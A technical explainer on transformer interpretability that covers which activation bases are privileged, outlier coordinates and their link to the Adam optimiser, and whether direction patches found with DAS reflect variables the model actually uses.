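None of these changes affects a single-neuron patch. Reordering only changes the neuron's index. Rescaling multiplies its base and source values by c and divides its outgoing weights by c, so the patch adds the same vector to the residual stream. The effect of patching a neuron therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, unlike the effect of patching a residual coordinate.

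Direction patches in this layer are less stable. Suppose we patch two ReLU units along (1, 1)/√2, then double the first unit and halve its outgoing weights. The equivalent patch must read along (0.5, 1)/√2 and write along (2, 1)/√2. An ordinary direction patch reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't reproduce this.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested the distinction on small image classifiers in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They transformed the input to a ReLU layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. Random reorderings and positive rescalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did, because the later layers could not fully compensate for the rotations.

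### Attention heads and the remaining sites

The attention and MLP outputs have to rotate with the residual stream, so the architecture doesn't single out any of their coordinates either. Within one MLP layer, only the hidden activations have coordinates that the architecture singles out, which matters when comparing the size of a circuit built from them with one built from the layer's output.

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot products of queries with keys determine how much weight the head gives to each position. The head then averages the values using those weights, and its output matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream.

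A head's weighted average is linear in its values, so multiplying every value by an invertible matrix A multiplies the average by A. Replacing W_O with W_O A⁻¹ cancels the change. The coordinates of a head's value space are therefore arbitrary, more so than those of the residual stream, because A can stretch and shear as well as rotate. The division into heads is not arbitrary in this way, because each head averages with its own weights, so A generally can't mix values from different heads. In models where several query heads share one set of values, those heads must also share A.

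Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. Multiplying each query by A and each key by the inverse transpose of A leaves every dot product unchanged. A can again be any invertible matrix, unless the model uses rotary position encoding.

Rotary encoding divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Any change of basis must commute with these rotations. Because different pairs rotate at different rates, it can't mix them. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, the only changes of basis left are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of adjustable values from 16,384 to 128. The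 architecture therefore singles out 64 planes, but no axes within them. Position encodings added to the token vectors at the input don't impose this restriction.

| Site | Changes of basis the weights can absorb | Privileged coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, after folding in the normalisation parameters | Any rotation or reflection | No |
| Residual stream, with RMSNorm gains kept separate | Reordering and sign flips | Only through the stored gains |
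| Attention output and MLP output | Same as the residual stream, and must change with it | No |
| MLP hidden units, ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | Yes |
| MLP hidden units, GELU | Reordering | Yes |
| MLP hidden units, SwiGLU | Reordering and rescaling of the value part | Yes |
| Values within one head | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix, with the inverse transpose on the other side | No |
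| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | Rotation and rescaling within each pair | Pairs are, single coordinates are not |

### Privileged, interpretable and used by the model

Three claims about a basis each need their own evidence: that it is privileged, that its units are interpretable, and that those units are the model's variables. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether individual units are interpretable, but they stress that features often don't align with such a basis. They add that neurons that correspond cleanly to one feature seem to be rare in large language models.

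A nonlinearity can still make concepts more likely to align with individual units. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units in image classifiers that matched a labelled concept, before and after rotating the basis. In a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU, the count fell as they rotated away from the original units. In a version trained without that ReLU, the count didn't fall, although it was lower to begin with. This supports looking at individual units where a nonlinearity acts on them, at least in image models. But a unit that matches a concept may have little influence on the output, so a match alone doesn't show that the model uses the unit.

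Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a stronger argument for taking units seriously. They prove that if two networks' activations are linearly related at two adjacent layers, and the nonlinearities in the earlier layer have a real effect on the task, then the units involved must match one to one between the networks, up to rescaling for ReLU. The guaranteed share of matching units is the minimum number the task requires divided by the width of the layer. If a task needs 200 units and the layer has 1,000, the guarantee covers only a fifth of the layer. Matching units can also be polysemantic in both networks.

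The ReLU units of the hierarchical equality network formed a privileged basis, yet DAS found the equality results along rotated directions. Conversely, a variable in the residual stream can lie along a specific direction even though the architecture privileges no basis there.

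## Do trained models give residual coordinates a special role anyway?

Trained models do give some residual coordinates a special role, to some extent. Large transformers have a few outlier coordinates, whose values can be up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate and stand out on almost every input. This would be very unlikely if a model stored its features along random directions, because each feature would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. Since the architecture itself doesn't favour any rotated basis over another, something about training must favour particular axes.

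### Measuring alignment with the axes

In the same study as their rotation test, Elhage and colleagues looked for outliers in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

They also wanted a measure that didn't depend on a threshold, so they calculated the kurtosis of the entries of each token's vector:

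kurtosis = mean of (hⱼ − h̄)⁴ / [mean of (hⱼ − h̄)²]²

Both means are over the coordinates j, and h̄ is the average entry. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with more extreme values has a higher one. In a large space, the entries of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, and so do the entries of a sum of such directions, so the kurtosis should be about 3 if the features pointed in random directions. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in the model's own coordinates, and almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating the same activations.

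One large coordinate is enough to produce high kurtosis. Suppose 1,279 entries follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and one entry is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, adding about 0.56 to a typical one, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. High kurtosis is therefore good evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary, but we can't infer much from it about the typical coordinate.

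### Normalisation and rounding errors

The outliers remained in the single-gain model from the rotation test, and the tails were, if anything, heavier. LayerNorm's separate gain for each coordinate was an obvious possible cause, but this result shows that the outliers can occur without it.

The other possible cause was rounding error. Their rotation test had shown that it doesn't matter when a trained model runs, but it could still affect training. They therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each point. Both performed essentially as well as the ordinary model, so transformers don't need a privileged basis in the residual stream to train well.

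In both models, the residual stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, however, the heavy tails came back when Elhage and colleagues rotated the activations into the basis in which the layers' weights operate. In the model with different rotations, the same step produced only small tails. The outliers thus follow the basis in which the model stores its weights, and they mostly build up when all the layers share that basis. Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimiser, Adam, because it also adjusts the weights in that basis, but they settled on it by elimination and didn't claim to have proved that it was the cause.

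### How Adam breaks the symmetry

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient g, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. Adam moves them by

−η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Adam calculates m and v separately for each weight, so it still makes fairly large updates to a weight with consistently small gradients.

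On the first step, this moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. For example, if two weights have the gradient (3, 1), then gradient descent steps by (3, 1) and Adam by (1, 1), leaving out the factor −η. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent now steps by that vector, which is its original step rotated. Adam steps by (1, 1) again, but its original step rotated would be (0, 1.41), so the change of basis has changed the direction in which Adam moves the model.

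The same is true of the matrices that write to the residual stream, where the gradient for RW₂ is R times the gradient for W₂. Two models that start as rotated copies of each other therefore remain so under gradient descent, but not under Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that models do remain copies under Adam if the change of basis only reorders coordinates or flips their signs, since squaring a gradient removes its sign.

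Singh showed the effect inside attention heads by training copies of a transformer that started with the same function but represented their queries and keys in differently rotated bases. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. The basis can therefore affect which function a model learns under Adam, as well as the coordinates in which the model stores it.

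This argument explains how the axes can come to matter under Adam. It doesn't explain why the result is a few very large coordinates.

### Training with other optimisers

Training the same model with and without Adam tests the Adam explanation directly. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

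*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made a fuller comparison with a 130-million-parameter model. It included the paper's own optimiser, OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's adaptive scaling but applies it along random directions instead of the weights' own axes.

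| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales each weight separately, like Adam) | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. OrthoAdam is the most informative comparison, because it matched Adam's speed and nearly matched its perplexity without the outliers.

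However, all five models also used a single-gain RMSNorm and a modified form of attention. In standard attention, a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to tends to put most of its weight on the first token. The modified form lets the weights add up to less than 1. When Kaul and colleagues went back to standard attention, kurtosis with OrthoAdam was 323. In longer runs of that kind, the extreme values were concentrated at the first token, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 at later tokens. Going back to a separate gain for each coordinate also restored the outliers, with a kurtosis of 381. We can fold these gains into the next matrix after training, but they can still influence which basis the model learns.

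*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci et al.) tested SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam's scaling in a rotated basis derived from the gradients. The paper uses a slightly different measure of kurtosis, whose minimum is 1. In a 125-million-parameter model, kurtosis was 44 to 61 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, depending on ε. With SOAP, it was 5.1, and perplexity was slightly lower.

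He and colleagues also prevented most outliers while keeping AdamW, by replacing the normalisation layers with other ways of stabilising training. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis rose above 600 with normalisation and stayed below 10 without it, at a similar loss. They concluded that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalisation and per-coordinate optimisers. This is consistent with the earlier LayerNorm test, in which Elhage and colleagues removed only the parts of normalisation that depend on the axes and kept the rescaling.

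Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning seems to matter less. On four of the eight benchmarks in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon, a rotation-equivariant optimiser, had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam. On two others, their kurtosis was slightly higher.

### Patching an outlier coordinate

Trained models can depend heavily on their outlier coordinates. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier only if disabling it does at least five times the usual damage to accuracy on a test task. Disabling one coordinate in the language model BERT-base means setting just 24 normalisation parameters to zero. Outliers also form early. *BERT Busters* (2021) tracks a smaller BERT model through training and finds that the normalisation parameters began to diverge after about 50,000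 steps, roughly when the loss started to fall.

A coordinate can be important to a model without standing for an important concept. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that some coordinates, such as coordinate 1423 in Qwen3-235B, are very large on most tokens whatever the input. They argue that the model uses these coordinates to rescale all the others. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector, so one very large entry shrinks the rest. The gains for these outlier coordinates are also tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, so the outliers themselves contribute little to the next layer's input.

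Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries, of which one is 100 and the others are each 1 or −1. Its root mean square is 3.32. A patch then changes the outlier from 100 to 50, which lowers the root mean square to 1.87. After normalisation, with a gain of 0.006 for the outlier and 1 for the rest, the next layer reads:

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The outlier | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Size of every other entry | 0.30 | 0.53 |

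The patch barely changes the outlier's own contribution but makes the other coordinates' contributions 77 per cent larger. If that changes the model's answer, the outlier coordinate has a real causal effect, but the effect comes from its scale. The coordinate need not represent anything that differs between the two prompts.

If an outlier coordinate is 1,000 in both the base and source runs, patching it does nothing, whereas setting it to zero could severely impair the model. If its value differs by 5 per cent between the runs, the patch changes it by 50, far more than an ordinary coordinate varies. An experimenter can check for rescaling by repeating the patch while holding the root mean square in each later normalisation layer at its base-run value. If the effect disappears, the coordinate was acting through normalisation.

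Researchers disagree about whether outliers are useful or just a by-product of training. Kaul and colleagues suggest that they are an artefact of the optimiser and match no meaningful feature of the input, and *S2D* (2026) also describes their extreme size as mostly an artefact. Qiu and colleagues found that limiting activations to 100 during training made a standard model diverge, while a limit of 1,000 slightly raised its final loss. They also found that adding an explicit gate after normalisation, which lets the model rescale activations directly, reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss. These results are compatible if models benefit from rescaling their activations but don't need outliers to do it. A model trained without a gate may still rely on its outliers, so they can dominate a patching experiment even if they are artefacts.

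### Do models share their other coordinates?

Outliers are only a small share of the coordinates, and the rest could still be arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026) by checking whether different models have coordinates that respond to the same inputs. They studied 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were Mamba models. The paper sometimes calls residual coordinates "neurons", but it didn't test MLP hidden units.

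To compare two models, they followed these steps:

1. Run both models on 627 sentences and average each residual coordinate over the tokens of each sentence. Leave out the first token, whose activations are often so large that they inflate the results.
2. For each coordinate of one model, use some of the sentences to find the coordinate of the other model that correlates with it most strongly.
3. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on held-out sentences, and take the average.
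4. Rotate one model's activations gradually towards a random basis, and repeat the matching at each stage.

A rotation doesn't change the distances between the sentences' vectors. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a rotation shouldn't change the average correlation either. De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. They also matched all 12 models' coordinates to fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences.

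| Compared with | Original coordinates | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original coordinates scored higher than rotated ones in all 12 model pairs, by 0.021 on average. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest score, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by a similar amount. For brain activity, rotation reduced the correlation by 17 per cent in one experiment and 27 per cent in the other, and it lowered every model's score in both.

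The effect is very consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variance, and 0.25 to about 6 per cent. The brain correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even at the most reliable locations in the brain, responses to the same sentence correlated at only about 0.1 between sessions.

The original coordinates also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, better than rotated ones did. The average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054 across five kinds of property. The original coordinates did better in all 12 models on grammar, but in only nine on the emotional ratings.

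De Varda and colleagues then trained a rotation to make the matches as good as possible. It produced better matches than the original coordinates for every model on every comparison. In the first experiment, an analysis of all the language-responsive brain locations gave correlations of 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for the original coordinates and 0.057 for the trained rotation. The original coordinates were about a third of the way from random to the trained rotation. The gap to the trained rotation was larger for other models and linguistic properties. De Varda and colleagues call the coordinates "partially canonical", meaning that they recur across systems more than random directions do, but much less than they could.

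Most of this preference develops during training. In Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the original coordinates averaged 0.003 before training, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible source, though they haven't tested this. If Adam leads a few MLP hidden units to dominate what a residual coordinate receives, that coordinate may respond to the same inputs as those units.

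These results make residual coordinates a slightly better default for patching than random directions, but a poor substitute for directions chosen for a particular target. The results are only correlations, since de Varda and colleagues didn't intervene on any coordinate.

### Unrelated frames in models from different seeds

Oskin reached an apparently opposite conclusion with 125-million-parameter transformers trained with AdamW. He compared the sets of directions that two models with different seeds use for intermediate content not yet converted into a prediction. He first aligned the models using the directions that determine their logits, which matched well (R² = 0.81). The sets of directions for intermediate content were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements of a single model.

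Oskin could also choose the basis in advance. He drew a random basis and added a training penalty for correlations between activation coordinates in that basis. Seven of eight training runs succeeded, and all seven models adopted the chosen basis. Their scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, although perplexity rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5. In another experiment, he tried 13 fixed rotations, inserting one at a time partway through the network, and none produced a clearly better or worse model.

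The two studies are compatible because a model can have a tendency towards certain coordinates without needing them. Oskin's experiments show that a model can work about equally well in many bases, as the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues did. De Varda and colleagues found that ordinary training has a weak tendency towards certain coordinates.

The measures also differ in what they can detect. Oskin compared the overall orientation of two frames, while de Varda and colleagues found the best match for each coordinate separately and averaged over many coordinates. A comparison of whole frames could easily miss an average gap of 0.02 in correlation, since if that gap were the cosine of an angle, the angle would be only about 1 degree away from 90. Model size is unlikely to explain the different results, because de Varda and colleagues included models as small as Oskin's. The amount of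 training might explain them, because Oskin trained on about 9 billion tokens, well before the point at which the preference grew most in the Pythia models.

A basis can be privileged within each image model without being shared between models. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found, as Godfrey and colleagues had, that retraining later layers couldn't make up for a rotation at a nonlinear layer. But networks trained from different seeds didn't converge on the same units, even when the networks were very wide.

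### The prediction direction

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, argues that the privileged direction in the residual stream is the prediction direction rather than a coordinate axis. The prediction direction is the row of the logit matrix U for the token the model currently predicts, so it changes whenever the predicted token changes.

Guda studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each, he removed the prediction direction from the activations and split the rest into a few directions along which prompts differ most, a second group along which they differ less, and a large remainder. On prompts with one-word answers, the prediction direction and the first two groups together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, however wide the model was. Disturbing the first group changed the model's output immediately, while disturbing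 the second changed it several tokens later. The remainder had little direct influence on the next token, but the model still needed it.

Guda interprets this as a hierarchy organised around the prediction direction. But he defined the groups by how much the activations vary along them after the prediction direction is removed, so their different effects could come from that variation rather than from any special relation to the prediction.

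At the end of the network, moving the activation along the prediction direction changes the predicted token's logit by construction. A successful patch there therefore confirms how the model reads out its answer without showing how the model computed it.

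## Can a patch work without finding a variable the model uses?

A patch can work without finding a variable the model uses. For a patch along a direction to change the output, the two runs must differ along that direction, and the rest of the network must respond to changes along it. Makelov and colleagues showed that the sum of two unrelated directions can meet both conditions even when each direction meets only one. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the rest of the network. The other is a dormant direction, which could change the output but hardly varies between inputs. Neither carries information from the input to the output when the model runs normally, but patching along their sum can.

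### A network with three hidden entries

Their example is a linear network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and x reaches the output only through h₃. The value of x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run.

| Patch | Patched h | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
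| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source and base vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 4/√2. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0). The change in h₁ has no effect on y, but h₂ has an output weight of 2, so its change raises y by 4. The output now equals that of the source run, although h₃ still has its base value.

The size of this leakage depends on the angle of the patched direction, as with the rotated pair of variables earlier. It is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference between the runs, so the most effective mixture has equal parts. Here the output weight of 2 compensates for this halving, but the effect doesn't require that weight. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which h₂ and h₃ both have a weight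 of 1 and h₁ varies twice as much as h₃. The patch again reproduces the source output.

### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads, called name movers, use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. MLP layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads and contributes little.

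The base and source prompts differ only in the order of the first two names, so the right answer is "Mary" in both. If the source prompt begins "Mary and John", its signal steers the name movers away from the second name, which is Mary in the base prompt. A patch that transfers only this signal should therefore make the model answer "John".

The scale used so far divides by the difference between the two runs, which is close to zero here. Makelov and colleagues instead measured the fractional decrease in the logit difference. With LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John), this is

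decrease = 1 − LD_patched / LD_base

A decrease of 0 per cent means no change, 100 per cent means the model favours neither name, and 200 per cent means a complete reversal. A negative value means the patch made the model more confident in "Mary". They also reported the flip rate, the share of patches after which the model predicts "John".

The experiment used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from training.

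The row-space test checks whether a direction relied on a disconnected part. The null space of the down-projection W₂ contains every vector that W₂ maps to zero, and the row space contains every vector perpendicular to the null space. Any direction v in the hidden activations is the sum of a null-space part, which is disconnected, and a row-space part. The test repeats the patch along the row-space part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch depended on variation that doesn't affect the MLP's output.

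Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later head. For the direction learned there, Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that affect the queries of three name mover heads as a stand-in for the row space, and treated the other 576 dimensions as disconnected.

| Patched | Decrease in logit difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
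| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned MLP direction moved the model almost halfway to a tie, while patching all the hidden activations, including that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of the effect. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture expected from the argument.

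The learned residual direction kept most of its effect in the row-space test, and two other results also suggest that the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, whereas a random direction's would be under 0.04. The heads that write the position signal were also the only components whose output along the learned direction depended on the order of the names.

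Larger subspaces gave a similar contrast. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP produced a decrease of 62 per cent. Separating the null-space and row-space parts of its directions reduced this to 17 per cent. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the effect about as large as before, at 190 and 200 per cent.

Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that changed which city the model gave for a landmark. Patching the whole MLP or only the row-space part had little effect. They proved that any such patch has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token as adding a suitable rank-one matrix (a column vector times a row vector) to W₂. ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, also adds a rank-one matrix to W₂. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that didn't store the fact. This would explain why other researchers found that ROME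 works whether or not a layer seems to hold the fact.

### Why MLP layers invite the effect

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units, and W₂ maps their activations to 768 residual coordinates. The row space of W₂ has at most 768 dimensions, so its null space has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304, or three quarters of the hidden dimensions. The same fraction applies to any MLP that is four times as wide as the residual stream.

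This null space very likely contains a direction that tracks the feature of interest. If an earlier layer has written the feature into the residual stream, W₁ and the nonlinearity carry it into the hidden activations, whether or not the MLP uses it. To test how well such information is preserved, Makelov and colleagues added or subtracted a random vector in the residual stream. A linear classifier on the hidden activations correctly identified whether the vector had been added or subtracted 87 per cent of the time when it was 1 per cent as long as the stream vector, and 99.6 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent as long.

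A suitable dormant direction is also available. W₂ has full rank, so the right change to the hidden activations can make the MLP write along any direction in the residual stream. If later heads respond to that direction, DAS only has to combine this change with a null-space direction that tracks the feature. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such mixtures in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

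As a test, they trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They added the change that the patch caused in this MLP's output to the output of the real layer 8. The direction they found had a larger effect than the one in the trained MLP. Random weights can't hold a learned variable, so this patch must work because of the layer's position in the network. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence, because it doesn't depend on how one splits a direction into parts.

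### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar flip rates, about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. But they interpreted the results differently, and argued that the row-space test rejects even h₃, the supposedly faithful direction in the three-entry network.

In that network the output weights (0, 2, 1) correspond to W₂, so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues found that patching with the row-space part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 per cent of the intended change.

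However, this vector has a length of only 0.45, and the patching formula requires a unit vector. Because the vector appears twice in the formula, the effect shrinks with the square of its length, which is 0.2. At unit length the row-space part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the output becomes

1 + (4/√5)(5/√5) = 5

According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues do in their code, would make h₃ look even worse. In this network, however, rescaling restores the whole effect and removes the gap.

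The correction doesn't fix the test, because the row-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies on the same line. Rescaling it gives the same unit vector, so this direction also passes with its full effect. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The test can't distinguish these directions because the row space here has only one dimension. GPT-2's MLP has a row space of up to 768 dimensions, where different directions can give different results.

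Wu and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Natural activations vary along many directions, and some of that variation can lie in the null space. A direction that tracks a variable well will therefore usually have a null-space part, which they consider a simple fact about geometry. The MLP has 3,072 coordinate axes and the row space has at most 768 dimensions, so on average at most a quarter of an axis's squared length lies in the row space. An ordinary single-neuron patch thus also uses a direction that lies mostly in the null space. Failing the row-space test is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model makes no use of a direction.

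They also consider a flip rate of 4.2 per cent a failed search, since GPT-2 answers about 92 per cent of these prompts correctly and DAS had reached about 85 per cent in their own work on another model. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, the measure gives a decrease of about 50 per cent although the model's answer stays the same.

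But the two names are rarely that close in likelihood on GPT-2's prompts. The average logit difference is about 3.3, so the right name is about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. Cutting that difference by 46.7 per cent would still leave the right name about six times as likely. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal, so no single component should be expected to reverse the answer, and that three components with effects like this one would be enough.

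The objection is stronger for the factual-recall experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues argue, this training may have produced a direction that only makes the model return the source run's answer.

Neither group thinks that GPT-2 relies on MLP layer 8 to pass on the order of the names. Wu and colleagues infer from the low flip rates that the layer's hidden activations contain very little information about the order. Makelov and colleagues found that the null-space part of the learned direction does track the order, but that the MLP's output is only weakly sensitive to the order. A researcher who required a high flip rate would have rejected the MLP direction, while one who relied on logit differences could have mistaken it for an important part of the circuit. The row-space test is weaker evidence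 than Makelov and colleagues suggested, but the −8 per cent result for the whole MLP and the experiment with random weights still count against the direction.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching the MLP direction had a larger effect (46.7 per cent) than patching the whole vector that contains it (−8 per cent). With a linear readout, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so the other 3,071 dimensions must push the output the opposite way. If the effects added exactly here, those dimensions would contribute about −55 per cent.

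Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this also fits another description, in which the MLP contains two real subspaces that carry the position signal with opposite effects, and patching one upsets the balance between them. They consider this unlikely because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair, even the random one.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, traced much of the excess to the way DAS is trained. They studied the final layer's output at the last token, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction that DAS had learned for film-review sentiment had three times that effect. On almost all tasks, patching directions learned with DAS's usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

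Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a patch pushes the output harder towards the expected answer, even beyond what the network produces on its own. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with a squared error that was smallest when the patch had the same effect as replacing the input. Across fourteen models, this change alone removed most of the excess push. They also found sites where DAS trained with cross-entropy had an effect but patching the whole state had no significant effect.

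A larger effect is therefore not better evidence for a direction, including the residual direction in GPT-2. Patching that direction has an effect of 140.7 per cent, which exceeds the 123.6 per cent from patching the whole residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues trained it to make the effect as large as possible. The evidence for the direction is its match with the name movers and with the heads that write the signal.

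### Exchanging the two directions with a rotation

In the three-entry network, which direction counts as faithful depends on the basis, as Makelov and colleagues point out themselves. Take three new perpendicular axes:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2

d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6

d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

Writing h and the output weights in this basis gives

h = (0.71x, −1.22x, 0)

y = 1.41h₁ + 1.73h₃

The network still computes y = x, but the first coordinate, the old mixed direction, now carries x to the output. The second coordinate is disconnected and the third is dormant. The old h₃ direction has become (0, −0.82, 0.58), a mixture of the disconnected and dormant coordinates. The two directions have swapped roles, and the network's function gives no reason to prefer either description.

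Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, which turns the network into

y = x − x + x

Replacing either positive copy of x with its source value gives the source output. The paper concludes that the network has more than one correct causal description.

In GPT-2, the position signal normally bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, while the suspicious direction is in the MLP's hidden activations. A rotation that swapped their roles would have to mix hidden units with residual coordinates, crossing the boundary between two components of the model. Makelov and colleagues say this is how GPT-2 differs from their small network.

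No MLP of the same form could produce the mixed coordinates, because the MLP applies a nonlinearity to each entry of m but not to h′. The addition at the end of the MLP isn't the obstacle, since h′ + W₂m is linear in both h′ and m. Rotating only the hidden activations wouldn't exchange the roles either, because the null space of W₂ would rotate with them and the patch on the whole MLP would still give −8 per cent.

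The architecture separates the MLP from the residual stream, but that doesn't mean a good explanation must respect the boundary. Makelov and colleagues defend the boundary on empirical grounds. Tasks that manipulate names in the prompt tend to rely on attention heads, while MLPs tend to matter for recalling facts, so explanations that mix the two are likely to be more complicated. They concede that calling the MLP direction illusory would be much harder to defend if explanations could mix components arbitrarily.

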